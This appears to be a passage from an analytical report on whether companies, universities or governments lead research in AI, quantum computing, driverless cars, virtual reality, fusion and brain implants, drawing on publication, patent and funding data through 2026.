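A count of notable models gives each one the same weight, so it can hide a large lead by the best few. Companies also differ in how often they release models. OpenAI had one notable model in 2025 for every 92,000 H100 equivalents of compute it was using at the end of the year, while Meta had one for every 333,000. Meta may have released fewer models for the same amount of work, or put more compute into each.

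Comparing developers by training compute gives more weight to the largest projects. Epoch AI classifies a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. In Stanford HAI's data, companies trained the models that used the most compute, but several leading developers no longer publish the details needed to estimate it precisely.

A high index for frontier models also partly reflects the decision to count only ten. Even if ten different developers had one model each, the index would be 1,000. If three developers had four, three and three of the models, it would be 3,400.

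Capability matters more to users, and it can differ widely between developers. In one of Stanford HAI's comparisons, OLMo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, scored 78.1% on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The best model scored 95.7%, so OLMo 3 made about five times as many errors. The remaining models scored between 91.3% and 94.3%. Counting models would hide OLMo 3's lower score, but the other scores are so close that ranking them gives little evidence of who leads.

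The 91% figure that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported covers only the best model on each test, so it leaves out every developer that comes second, even by a tiny margin. It also includes models that companies built with universities. The figure supports the view that companies lead in capability but doesn't measure how far ahead they are.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that competition in R&D could weaken if a few companies control the most advanced models. An index of 995 for all notable models doesn't rule this out, because most of the developers it covers may be unable to match the leaders.

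### Who writes the papers

Companies lead in notable AI models, but universities publish the most papers. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from companies and 4.6% from nonprofits. These shares exclude publications whose authors had no known employer, and they give minor and major papers equal weight.

Highly cited papers are a better guide to influence. Companies alone produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021 and 19 of those from 2022, but only 6 of those from 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five. At least one of Google's papers must therefore have had co-authors from outside industry, so companies may have partly shifted from writing papers alone to writing them with universities. The 2024 ranking may change as the papers gain citations.

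Studies of conference papers put the start of the decline earlier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead counted papers that acknowledged company funding. The share of such papers at ten leading conferences rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This method misses company research whose authors don't list their employer as a funder.

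Joint papers by companies and universities also became less common. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted authors' employers from 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share of joint papers rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell through 2023. All three studies suggest that the trend Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described had ended by about the time their own data stopped.

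Companies' share of papers can fall without them publishing fewer papers. The number of papers at the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied grew by 82% between 2021 and 2024, so companies' share could have fallen by up to 45%, for example from 30% to 16.5%, with no drop in the number of company papers.

### Less research or fewer publications?

Growth elsewhere can't fully explain the decline, because companies have also been hiring more researchers and spending more on R&D. They may be doing less of the open-ended research that leads to papers, or publishing less of the research they do.

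Several findings suggest that companies are publishing less of their AI research rather than retreating from AI. Their spending, computing power and output of notable models show no sign of a retreat. The papers they still publish are influential. Gnewuch and Ruas divided the number of citations that company-funded papers received from AI papers by the number expected if all papers were equally likely to be cited. This ratio passed 1 by 2021 and kept rising, while the share of papers that were company-funded fell.

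The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. This comparison is less reliable because they calculated the percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method inflates the percentages for small groups, and company-funded papers were by far the smallest group.

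Changes in what companies disclose are also consistent with selective publication. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check whether each paper provided seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including code, data and a description of the hardware. Since 2018, company papers have scored higher than purely academic ones on these measures more often than they have scored lower. But at all five conferences in 2024, academic papers were still more likely to share code. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic work or describe material that no longer gives the company an advantage.

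Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) provide some support for the first of these suggestions in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*. They compared the content of language-technology papers from 2000 to 2022, including the methods and datasets mentioned, and found that company and university papers had become more alike. This could also be because universities adopted techniques from companies, such as the transformer.

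Many start-ups publish almost nothing in scientific journals or at conferences. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched for papers led by researchers at 317 AI start-ups that had reached valuations of over $1 billion. Researchers at more than half of the companies had never led a paper, according to 许悦 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a news report in *China Science Daily*. The start-ups together led about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of all citations to the start-ups' papers.

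Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce new models. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, told the newspaper that where companies publish matters less than whether they release enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on the work.

Open-ended research may still have declined. A company can hire more scientists and buy more chips while moving both towards product development, and outsiders would still see spending rise and papers fall. Arora and colleagues used share and takeover prices to test earlier corporate science, but those tests would be hard to repeat for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when the decline in papers began. The evidence is therefore stronger that companies are publishing less of their research than that they are doing less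 of it, but it can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

### Patents

Patents could reveal research that companies don't publish in papers. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 total, the United States for 12.1% and Europe for about 3%. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015.

Judged by citations, American AI patents look more influential than Chinese ones. American patents received 51.9% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 29.8%. Ten years after publication, about 19% of American AI patents had no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, which raises the American share of the total, but the ten-year comparison largely avoids this problem. Patents in every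 country mostly cite others from the same country, and standards for granting patents vary, so neither patent counts nor citations rank countries reliably.

These national totals don't show whether companies or universities own the patents. Yamauchi and Katsurai cite an earlier study in which computer and electronics companies held about half of AI patents. That suggests companies play a large role, but it doesn't show whether a few of them dominate.

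Patents may also be a poor measure of the most valuable AI research, because companies can have good reasons to neither publish nor patent it. Nur Ahmed told *China Science Daily* that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies usually gain little from disclosing technical advances. Google applied for patents on parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, noted that nobody pays Google to use it.

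### How China differs

Chinese companies also build most of their country's notable models, but the public sector accounts for a larger share of published research than it does in the United States. Government institutions produced 25.1% of Chinese AI publications in 2024, compared with at most about 13% of American ones. Companies produced 18% in China and about 24% in the United States. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, contributed to five of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, as many as Microsoft.

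Authors in China contributed to 33 of the top 100 papers from 2021 and 41 of those from 2024, while the number with authors in the United States fell from 64 to 46. Papers with authors in both countries count for both. China led in total publications, with 17.8% compared with 7.3% for the United States, but the country was unknown for 39% of publications, so the true shares could be quite different.

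National totals also combine different kinds of research. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. For each country and topic, they calculated:

specialisation = topic's share of the country's papers ÷ topic's share of the world's papers

A value above 1 means that a topic makes up a larger share of a country's papers than of the world's. If image processing made up 6% of a country's papers and 3% of the world's, the country's value for that topic would be 2. American research had values above 1 across a wide range of topics, especially in language and robotics. China's strengths were mainly in computer vision and older statistical methods. Countries tended to develop new strengths in topics close to their existing ones. The data end in 2021, before China's recent language models,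 so they don't show whether its specialisation in vision has continued.

National counts also make the boundary between Chinese and American research look clearer than it is. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data were Chinese. Among company laboratories, Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in China owned by an American company, had the most joint papers, and Alibaba had the second most. A large American technology firm therefore controls much of this corporate research in China.

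Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, have released the weights of some of their leading models, so researchers elsewhere can study these models directly. By contrast, the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models, was access through a company's online service. Paper counts don't include the contribution Chinese companies make by releasing weights. These releases may not continue, because a company that releases weights to attract users could stop once it can charge for access. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of some of its strongest models.

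## Quantum computing, driverless cars and moonshot units inside large firms

Alphabet leads the American market for driverless taxis, and Google is one of several leaders in quantum computing. Both efforts built on science that public agencies helped fund. Meta has lost roughly $90 billion on virtual and augmented reality and is now slowing that work to spend more on AI.

### How X chooses and stops projects

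X, Alphabet's moonshot laboratory, starts with a large problem and then looks for a technology that might solve it. Its head, Astro Teller, told IEEE Spectrum that starting with a technology sometimes leads to wonderful things but is less efficient. Teller (2016) wrote in *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* that X's projects should have some hope of working within five to ten years. That is at the short end of long-horizon research.

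An idea goes through four stages:

1. Investigators spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars looking for its biggest risks.
2. A couple of people spend a few months building prototypes of the hardest parts and working out whether the product could make money. Only a handful of ideas survive.
3. A team of usually fewer than ten people spends about a year on the remaining risks. X calls this stage Foundry and expects to stop half the projects in it.
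4. The survivors get a general manager and become full projects.

Teams at X earn more money by removing a major risk, so they gain little from progress on the easy parts. They also agree at the start on "kill signals", results that mean they should stop. Foghorn, an investigation that X stopped by 2016, made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how the fuel would compete with petrol on price within ten years.

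A hypothetical example shows how much stopping early can save. Suppose X examines 100 ideas for $5,000 each, builds prototypes of ten for $500,000 each, and puts four through Foundry for $3 million each. If two survive, X has spent $17.5 million, whereas putting all 100 through Foundry would have cost $300 million. That success rate matches the "2% hit rate" that Teller gave in 2025, according to *CEO of Alphabet's X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot* (Malik, 2025). But the method depends on cheap early tests, and a few thousand dollars isn't enough to find out whether a million-qubit computer will work.

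Outsiders see few of the failures. Teller told Popular Science, in *Google [X]'s Astro Teller Sees The Future*, that X had just ended its largest project so far, which had employed more than 20 people for over two years. He would not say what it was, because X had never announced it.

### A success and a closure at X

Google Brain, an AI research group, began at X in 2011 and later moved to Google, which used its work in many products. Universities had developed the neural networks it used, and one of its founders, Andrew Ng, was a Stanford professor. Teller told The New York Times in 2015 that the value Google Brain was producing for Google was comparable to the total cost of X. Alphabet stands to benefit from that comparison and did not publish the figures behind it. If the comparison is roughly right, Google Brain alone produced enough value to cover the cost of X's failed projects up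 to then.

Loon, the internet balloon project, also began in 2011. The team met an early milestone, a balloon that could stay up for three months, and by 2016 it was trying to reduce the cost. Loon became a separate Alphabet company in 2018 and started commercial service in Kenya in July 2020. Alphabet closed it in January 2021 because Loon had not found a way to make the service cheap enough.

Alphabet reported Loon's costs only as part of Other Bets, its segment for businesses outside Google. The segment lost about $4.5 billion in 2020. A SoftBank-backed company also invested $125 million in Loon in 2019. Some of the work continued in Taara, which sends data through the air with lasers and became an independent company in 2025.

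Loon failed for the same reason as Foghorn, but took almost ten years to do so. Teams may find it harder to act on a signal to shut down a project once it has customers and hundreds of staff. Teller wrote in 2016 that projects leaving X had a high survival rate, but several of those he listed have since closed, including the Tango augmented-reality software in 2018 and the Glass headset in 2023.

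X now sets up more of its projects as independent companies. A venture fund invests only in these companies, and Alphabet holds a minority stake in the fund, according to All Global News' *Alphabet's Moonshot Projects*. Outside investors can keep a project going after Alphabet loses interest. They may also want a return sooner than Alphabet would, and if they take control, the research no longer belongs to a large technology firm.

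### From DARPA's contests to Waymo

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere since the 1980s. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. None finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, just over seven miles.

Five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile race in October 2005. A Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won the $2 million prize with a car supplied by Volkswagen, and Carnegie Mellon took second and third place. Carnegie Mellon then won a 2007 contest in simulated city traffic. Google hired Thrun and Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, and started its own driverless car project in 2009.

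Google spent about $1.1 billion on driverless cars from 2009 to 2015, according to court filings in a later lawsuit against Uber. That is about 550 times the 2005 prize, which was only a small part of what public agencies and sponsors had spent on the universities' research. The project became a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in December 2016. It began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver in the car, and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

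Google and Alphabet paid for nearly ten years of work before Waymo had a paying passenger. Alphabet's Other Bets, including Waymo, lost about $10 billion in total from 2016 to 2018, so the companies had probably spent between $1.1 billion and $11 billion on Waymo by then.

In Scientific American, Loeb and Tripathi found it remarkable that companies were taking the lead over nonprofits on some risky projects. In driverless cars, Google took the lead only after university teams had shown that the technology could work, which is the best order under Aghion and colleagues' model. Google's investment was still risky, because driving safely among pedestrians is much harder than crossing an empty desert.

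### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's robotaxi service covered 14 American cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could use it without a waiting list, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

Waymo does not publish detailed fleet sizes. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The minimum figures for ten cities add up to 3,600.

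Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Waymo has to pay for those miles too, so demand for rides alone is not enough to make the business profitable.

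The main competitors are also companies. Amazon owns Zoox, and Tesla is developing its own service. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Companies therefore lead the work on driverless taxis. A large technology firm is ahead in the United States, but the five large technology firms do not lead everywhere.

A serious accident or continuing losses could still end the work. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless-taxi company, Cruise. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo has had outside investors since 2020, when it raised an initial $2.25 billion, so it no longer depends on Alphabet alone for funding.

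### Qubits and error correction

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both until someone measures it. A few hundred qubits can represent more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe, as *Quantum Computing's Revolutionary Promise Is Bringing Real-World Solutions* (2026) explains. Measuring the qubits reveals only one of those possibilities, so a quantum algorithm has to make the right answer likely to appear. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as simulating molecules and breaking some forms of encryption.

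Qubits are also very easily disturbed, and useful calculations may need many millions of operations. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, even a calculation with 1,000 operations has only a 37% chance of having no errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Quantum error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical qubits. Repeated checks locate errors without measuring the information itself. How well an error-correcting code protects the information depends on its distance, d, the smallest number of errors that can change the information without being detected. A code can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down.

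Counts of logical qubits can therefore mislead. In September 2026 the specialist company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) pointed out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the code had a distance of 2. Such a code can detect one error but can't correct it, so the operator usually has to throw away the result and start again.

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, stored a single logical qubit in a code of distance 7, using 101 physical qubits. Its error rate was about 0.143% per round of checks. Each time Google increased the distance by two, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14:

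error rate at distance d = 0.143% ÷ 2.14^((d − 7)/2)

If this continued, an error rate below one in a million would require a code distance of 27. A code of this type with distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, so each logical qubit would take 1,457. A useful machine might need thousands of logical qubits, so groups are competing to find more efficient codes as well as to build bigger chips.

### Who leads in quantum computing

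The table compares some of the main results. The 2026 entries come from Hughes's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (2026), Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) and an IBM announcement (2026).

| Organisation | Type | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, MIT, QuEra and NIST | Universities, specialist company and government laboratory | 2023 | Calculations with up to 48 logical qubits |
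| Google | Large technology firm | 2024 | Errors fell as the code grew, on a 105-qubit chip |
| Caltech | University | 2025 | An array of about 6,100 atoms for use as qubits |
| University of Science and Technology of China | State university | 2025 | Errors fell as the code grew, on a 107-qubit chip |
| IBM and the University of Chicago | Computer company and university | 2026 | A calculation on logical circuits beyond leading classical simulations |
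| Quantinuum | Specialist company | 2026 | A record-low failure rate of 0.0005% |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase | Specialist company and bank | 2026 | An optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits |
| Google | Large technology firm | 2026 | A 98.30% win rate on a task with a classical limit of 88.89% |

No organisation leads on every measure. Google is the only one of the five large technology firms that appears in the table. The Chinese group matched Willow's basic achievement about a year later, although its error rate fell by a factor of only about 1.4 at each step. Quantinuum's failure rate is one in 200,000, which suggests, according to Hughes, that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than expected.

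Most of these results are still steps towards a useful machine. Caltech's atoms did not perform a large calculation. The Harvard group's 48 logical qubits, like Infleqtion's 30, relied on detecting errors. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit operations in their largest trial of the optimisation algorithm, but did not show that the whole calculation was protected against errors.

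Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies: 27 delivered, 21 announced and 2 late. Companies choose their own targets, and some milestones are counted as delivered solely on the company's word. The tracker leaves out universities and government laboratories, so it can't show how much of the field's progress comes from companies. Still, the number of companies listed suggests that corporate work on quantum computing is much less concentrated than the building of frontier AI models.

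Public institutions did most of the early research behind quantum computing. In the mid-1980s John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis showed at the University of California, Berkeley, that an electrical circuit large enough to hold could behave like a single quantum particle. The US Department of Energy helped fund the work, which won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics and underlies the chips that Google and IBM build. Government researchers at NIST built one of the first quantum logic gates from a trapped ion in 1995, and Quantinuum's machines also use trapped ions. Companies contributed too. Peter Shor was at Bell Labs in 1994 when he found the algorithm that made quantum computers a threat to encryption.

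Google entered the field partly by recruiting Martinis and much of his team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2014. Public money also still supports companies. DARPA is assessing which of them could build a useful quantum computer by 2033, and Atom Computing, a specialist company, said in October 2026 that it had reached the final stage of the assessment.

Google and IBM can fund quantum research from their other businesses, but their managers could choose to spend the money elsewhere. Specialist companies depend on investors' confidence, and the Chinese university group depends on continued state support. Because the field has many independent funders, it would probably survive the loss of any one laboratory.

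### Disputed quantum results

In 2019 Google said that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In 2022 Chinese researchers published a method that took about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. Google's machine had worked as described, but Google had underestimated how much classical methods could improve.

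Better classical methods could also overturn IBM's 2026 result with the University of Chicago, because it too involves a comparison with the leading classical methods of the time. Google's 98.30% win rate is harder to overturn because no classical strategy can win more than 88.89% of the time, or eight times in nine, although exceeding that limit doesn't make the task useful.

The dispute over Microsoft's work is more basic, because critics doubt that its qubits exist. Since the mid-2000s Microsoft has pursued "topological" qubits, which should be naturally resistant to errors. They depend on Majorana zero modes, unusual quantum states at the ends of very thin wires. In 2021 a Microsoft-backed group in Delft retracted a 2018 paper in *Nature* that had reported strong evidence for these states.

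Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1 in February 2025. *Nature* published a paper about the underlying device on the same day, but its editors noted that the results were not evidence that the device contained Majorana zero modes. The physicist Henry Legg then argued that the test Microsoft used to identify these modes was unreliable. Microsoft rejected the criticism and said it had newer data. Microsoft's less controversial results came from running its error-correction software on machines built by Quantinuum and Atom Computing.

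### Meta's losses on virtual and augmented reality

Ivan Sutherland built an early head-mounted display at Harvard in the 1960s, partly with money from DARPA (then ARPA). Meta entered the field in 2014 by buying the start-up Oculus. Its Reality Labs division, which develops headsets and smart glasses, lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to Meta (2026). The 2025 loss was nearly five times what all American universities spent on computer and information science in fiscal 2024.

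Reality Labs' losses don't measure its research spending. The division had sales of $2.2 billion in 2025, so its costs were about $21.4 billion. Those costs include making and selling devices, and Meta's accounts don't show how much went to research. The division's total losses had reached nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026).

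The spending has given Meta a strong position in a weak market. Its Quest headsets have the largest installed base in virtual reality (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026), but the division's revenue fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter of 2026. Meta plans to launch lighter virtual-reality glasses for $1,299.99 in spring 2027 and has not announced another Quest.

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Meta would slow its investment in virtual reality to prioritize "personal superintelligence." Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Meta would still be investing heavily, since even the lower figure exceeds most companies' entire R&D budgets.

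### Do founders and advertising profits protect long projects?

Meta could afford Reality Labs because of its advertising business. It earned $196.2 billion from advertising in 2025, and the division's loss equaled about 10% of that. Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion, more than five times the loss.

That protection has weakened as Meta spends more on data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising revenue rose to $63.1 billion, but capital spending was $34.9 billion and free cash flow fell to −$2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta is still very profitable, but its virtual reality work now has to compete with AI for money.

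Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects its long-horizon research from other shareholders. He owns 13% of the company but controls 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). In October 2026 his holding companies, which held 56.1% of the votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares on their own (Meta, 2026, *Schedule 14C*). Meta can use these shares to raise money or pay staff without reducing his control. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

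Zuckerberg did not urgently need the new shares to stay in charge of Meta. The company could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The new shares would also let him sell part of his stake to pay a possible California wealth tax while keeping his votes.

The best test of this protection came in 2022, when Meta's share price collapsed. The investment firm Altimeter Capital publicly urged Meta to limit its spending on virtual and augmented reality to $5 billion a year. Meta laid off 11,000 people that November, but Reality Labs' loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. A chief executive whom shareholders could remove would have found it much harder to let the loss grow. Zuckerberg's voting control offered no protection against the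 slowdown in 2026, which followed a change in his own priorities.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have also long held a majority of votes at their company. Brin oversaw X in its early years, and Teller worked closely with Page, according to Fortune. Their support didn't save Loon, and Bloomberg later reported, in January 2024, that X was laying off dozens of people and looking for more outside investment.

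Long projects can also survive without a controlling founder. Microsoft has funded research on topological qubits for about twenty years, and IBM has worked on quantum computing since the 1990s. Neither company relies mainly on advertising. Quantum research may be easier to sustain because a laboratory costs far less than a division that makes consumer devices.

Large profits do not guarantee that a firm will continue a long-term project. Apple could easily have afforded to continue its car project, but ended it in February 2024 after about ten years and a reported cost of more than $10 billion. It moved some of the staff to AI.

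## Fusion, brain implants, longevity and space flight

The five large technology firms do little of the research in these four fields, although Alphabet owns one of the best-funded longevity companies. Governments paid for most of the early science in all four and still supply most of the money for fusion. Private money goes mostly to a few start-ups and former start-ups, several of which each depend on a single very rich founder or investor.

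### Who pays for fusion

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles that would cool if it touched a solid container. Most projects use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with strong magnets. Others use lasers or pulses of electricity to compress a small fuel target for a tiny fraction of a second.

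Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) counts €20.35 billion of fusion funding in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US from 2022 to 2025. Governments supplied 78% of it. Even in the US, which has more fusion start-ups than any other country, about two thirds of the money was public. Fusion for Energy is the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, a giant tokamak that seven partners, including the EU, the US, China and Russia, are building in France.

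Companies' share of the money is larger when counted by recipient rather than by source. Private investors supplied 22% of the total, but companies received about 43% because governments gave them about €4.2 billion. But €3.73 billion of that public money went to state-controlled Chinese companies, and some of it is registered capital that their owners may not have paid in yet. Excluding the €3.73 billion, companies received about 30% of the remaining total.

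Private funding has since jumped. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to a Fusion Industry Association survey of 56 companies, summarised in the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). That was 70% more than in the previous year (Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026)). Private investors seem to have caught up with the five governments, which provided about €4 billion a year from 2022 to 2025, roughly equal to $4.48 billion. Andrew Holland, the chief executive of the Fusion Industry Association, which is the companies' trade body, said that private investment now dominates fusion, but that is a stronger claim than these figures support.

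Five American companies have raised most of the private money for fusion, about $1 billion or more each. In June 2026, The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* reported that Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised roughly $3 billion, TAE Technologies $1.79 billion, Helion $1.5 billion, and Pacific Fusion and Shine Technologies about $1 billion each. Together, these amounts were about 58% of the $14.24 billion that companies have reported to the trade body. Commonwealth raised another $1 billion at the end of July (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

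Fusion for Energy's *Global Investment in the Private Fusion Sector* (2025) includes Chinese state companies and gives a similar result. Commonwealth, TAE, China Fusion Energy and NEO Fusion had raised 59% of the €13 billion that went to fusion companies worldwide. No company outside these four can have had more than TAE's 9.8%, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between about 930 and 1,320. Company funding in fusion is therefore about as concentrated as the production of notable AI models, but the leading companies are entirely different.

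Most fusion companies are also short of money. Companies in the trade body's survey estimated that they would need an average of $2.7 billion each to make a power plant commercially viable. If all 56 needed that much, the total would be about $150 billion, more than ten times what they have raised.

### Who has the best fusion results

Publicly funded machines hold the main records. One measure is fusion gain, Q:

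Q = energy released by fusion ÷ energy used to heat the fuel

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laser laboratory that mainly serves nuclear weapons research, released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. It reached a gain of about 4 in 2025. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so it is still far from producing useful power. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) blog, that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy.

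A power plant also has to keep the reaction going or repeat it quickly. WEST, a public French tokamak, sustained a plasma for a record 1,337 seconds in February 2025, but under conditions that would produce little fusion. ITER aims to sustain a gain of 10 for about 400 seconds. It plans to start operating around 2034 and begin high-performance operation in 2039.

Commonwealth may get an important result much sooner. It aims for a gain above 2, in pulses of about ten seconds, from its SPARC tokamak, which has roughly a fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. The company's chief executive said in August 2026 that SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). In 2025 Commonwealth hoped to achieve net fusion energy by 2026, but it now plans to start SPARC in 2027.

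SPARC builds on public research. Commonwealth's founders worked at MIT on Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak funded by the US Department of Energy. On its last day of operation, in 2016, the machine set a plasma pressure record that still stands, according to Shankland's *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026). Commonwealth thinks a small machine can work because fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the pressure gives four times the power from the same volume.

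Companies say they employ more than 16,000 people in fusion, though that figure probably includes many who do no research. EUROfusion, which coordinates Europe's public laboratories, has about 4,800 researchers and staff. Companies also publish far less. The ten newer companies with the most papers have published about 1,200 between them. General Atomics, an older American company, has published 8,567 papers, but it operates a tokamak that the US government pays for. Many aerospace companies also do publicly funded research.

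### Buying electricity is not funding research

Large technology firms take part in fusion mainly as future customers. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy 50 megawatts from Helion by 2028, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth's first power plant, planned for the early 2030s. Under these power purchase agreements, the customer promises to pay for electricity once the plant delivers it, and normally pays nothing if the plant never works.

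If Google pays $100 per megawatt-hour and the plant runs 90% of the time, Google would pay about $158 million a year in the 2030s, but nothing towards the research needed to build the plant. The agreement can still help Commonwealth raise money, because investors can see that it already has a customer for its power. Eni, an Italian oil and gas company, is also a future customer, with an agreement worth more than $1 billion.

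Buying shares pays for research. Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy Ventures took part in Commonwealth's $863 million funding round in 2025, according to *The Global Nuclear Fusion Energy Market 2026-2046*. They did not publish their individual contributions, so Google's share of Commonwealth's research funding can't be calculated.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from nerve cells, and software turns the signals into cursor movements or words. With federal support, researchers at the University of Utah developed the electrodes used in most of the early human trials. BrainGate, a research programme that began at Brown University, first implanted them in a paralysed man in 2004. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Veterans Affairs and DARPA have helped fund BrainGate.

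The start-up Cyberkinetics conducted the first BrainGate trial, but universities and hospitals took over after it ran short of money. In Aghion and colleagues' model, it is never best for a university to take over a project from a company. But the model assumes that a company can always find the money for a stage worth completing, and Cyberkinetics could not.

University teams later produced several of the leading results. In 2021 BrainGate researchers at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with about 97% accuracy.

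Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, has recruited patients faster than BrainGate, which had 14 participants in the seventeen years to 2021. Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 and had reached 26 patients by about June 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*. Seven of them had their operations at a public hospital in London (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*), so even this trial relies partly on public institutions.

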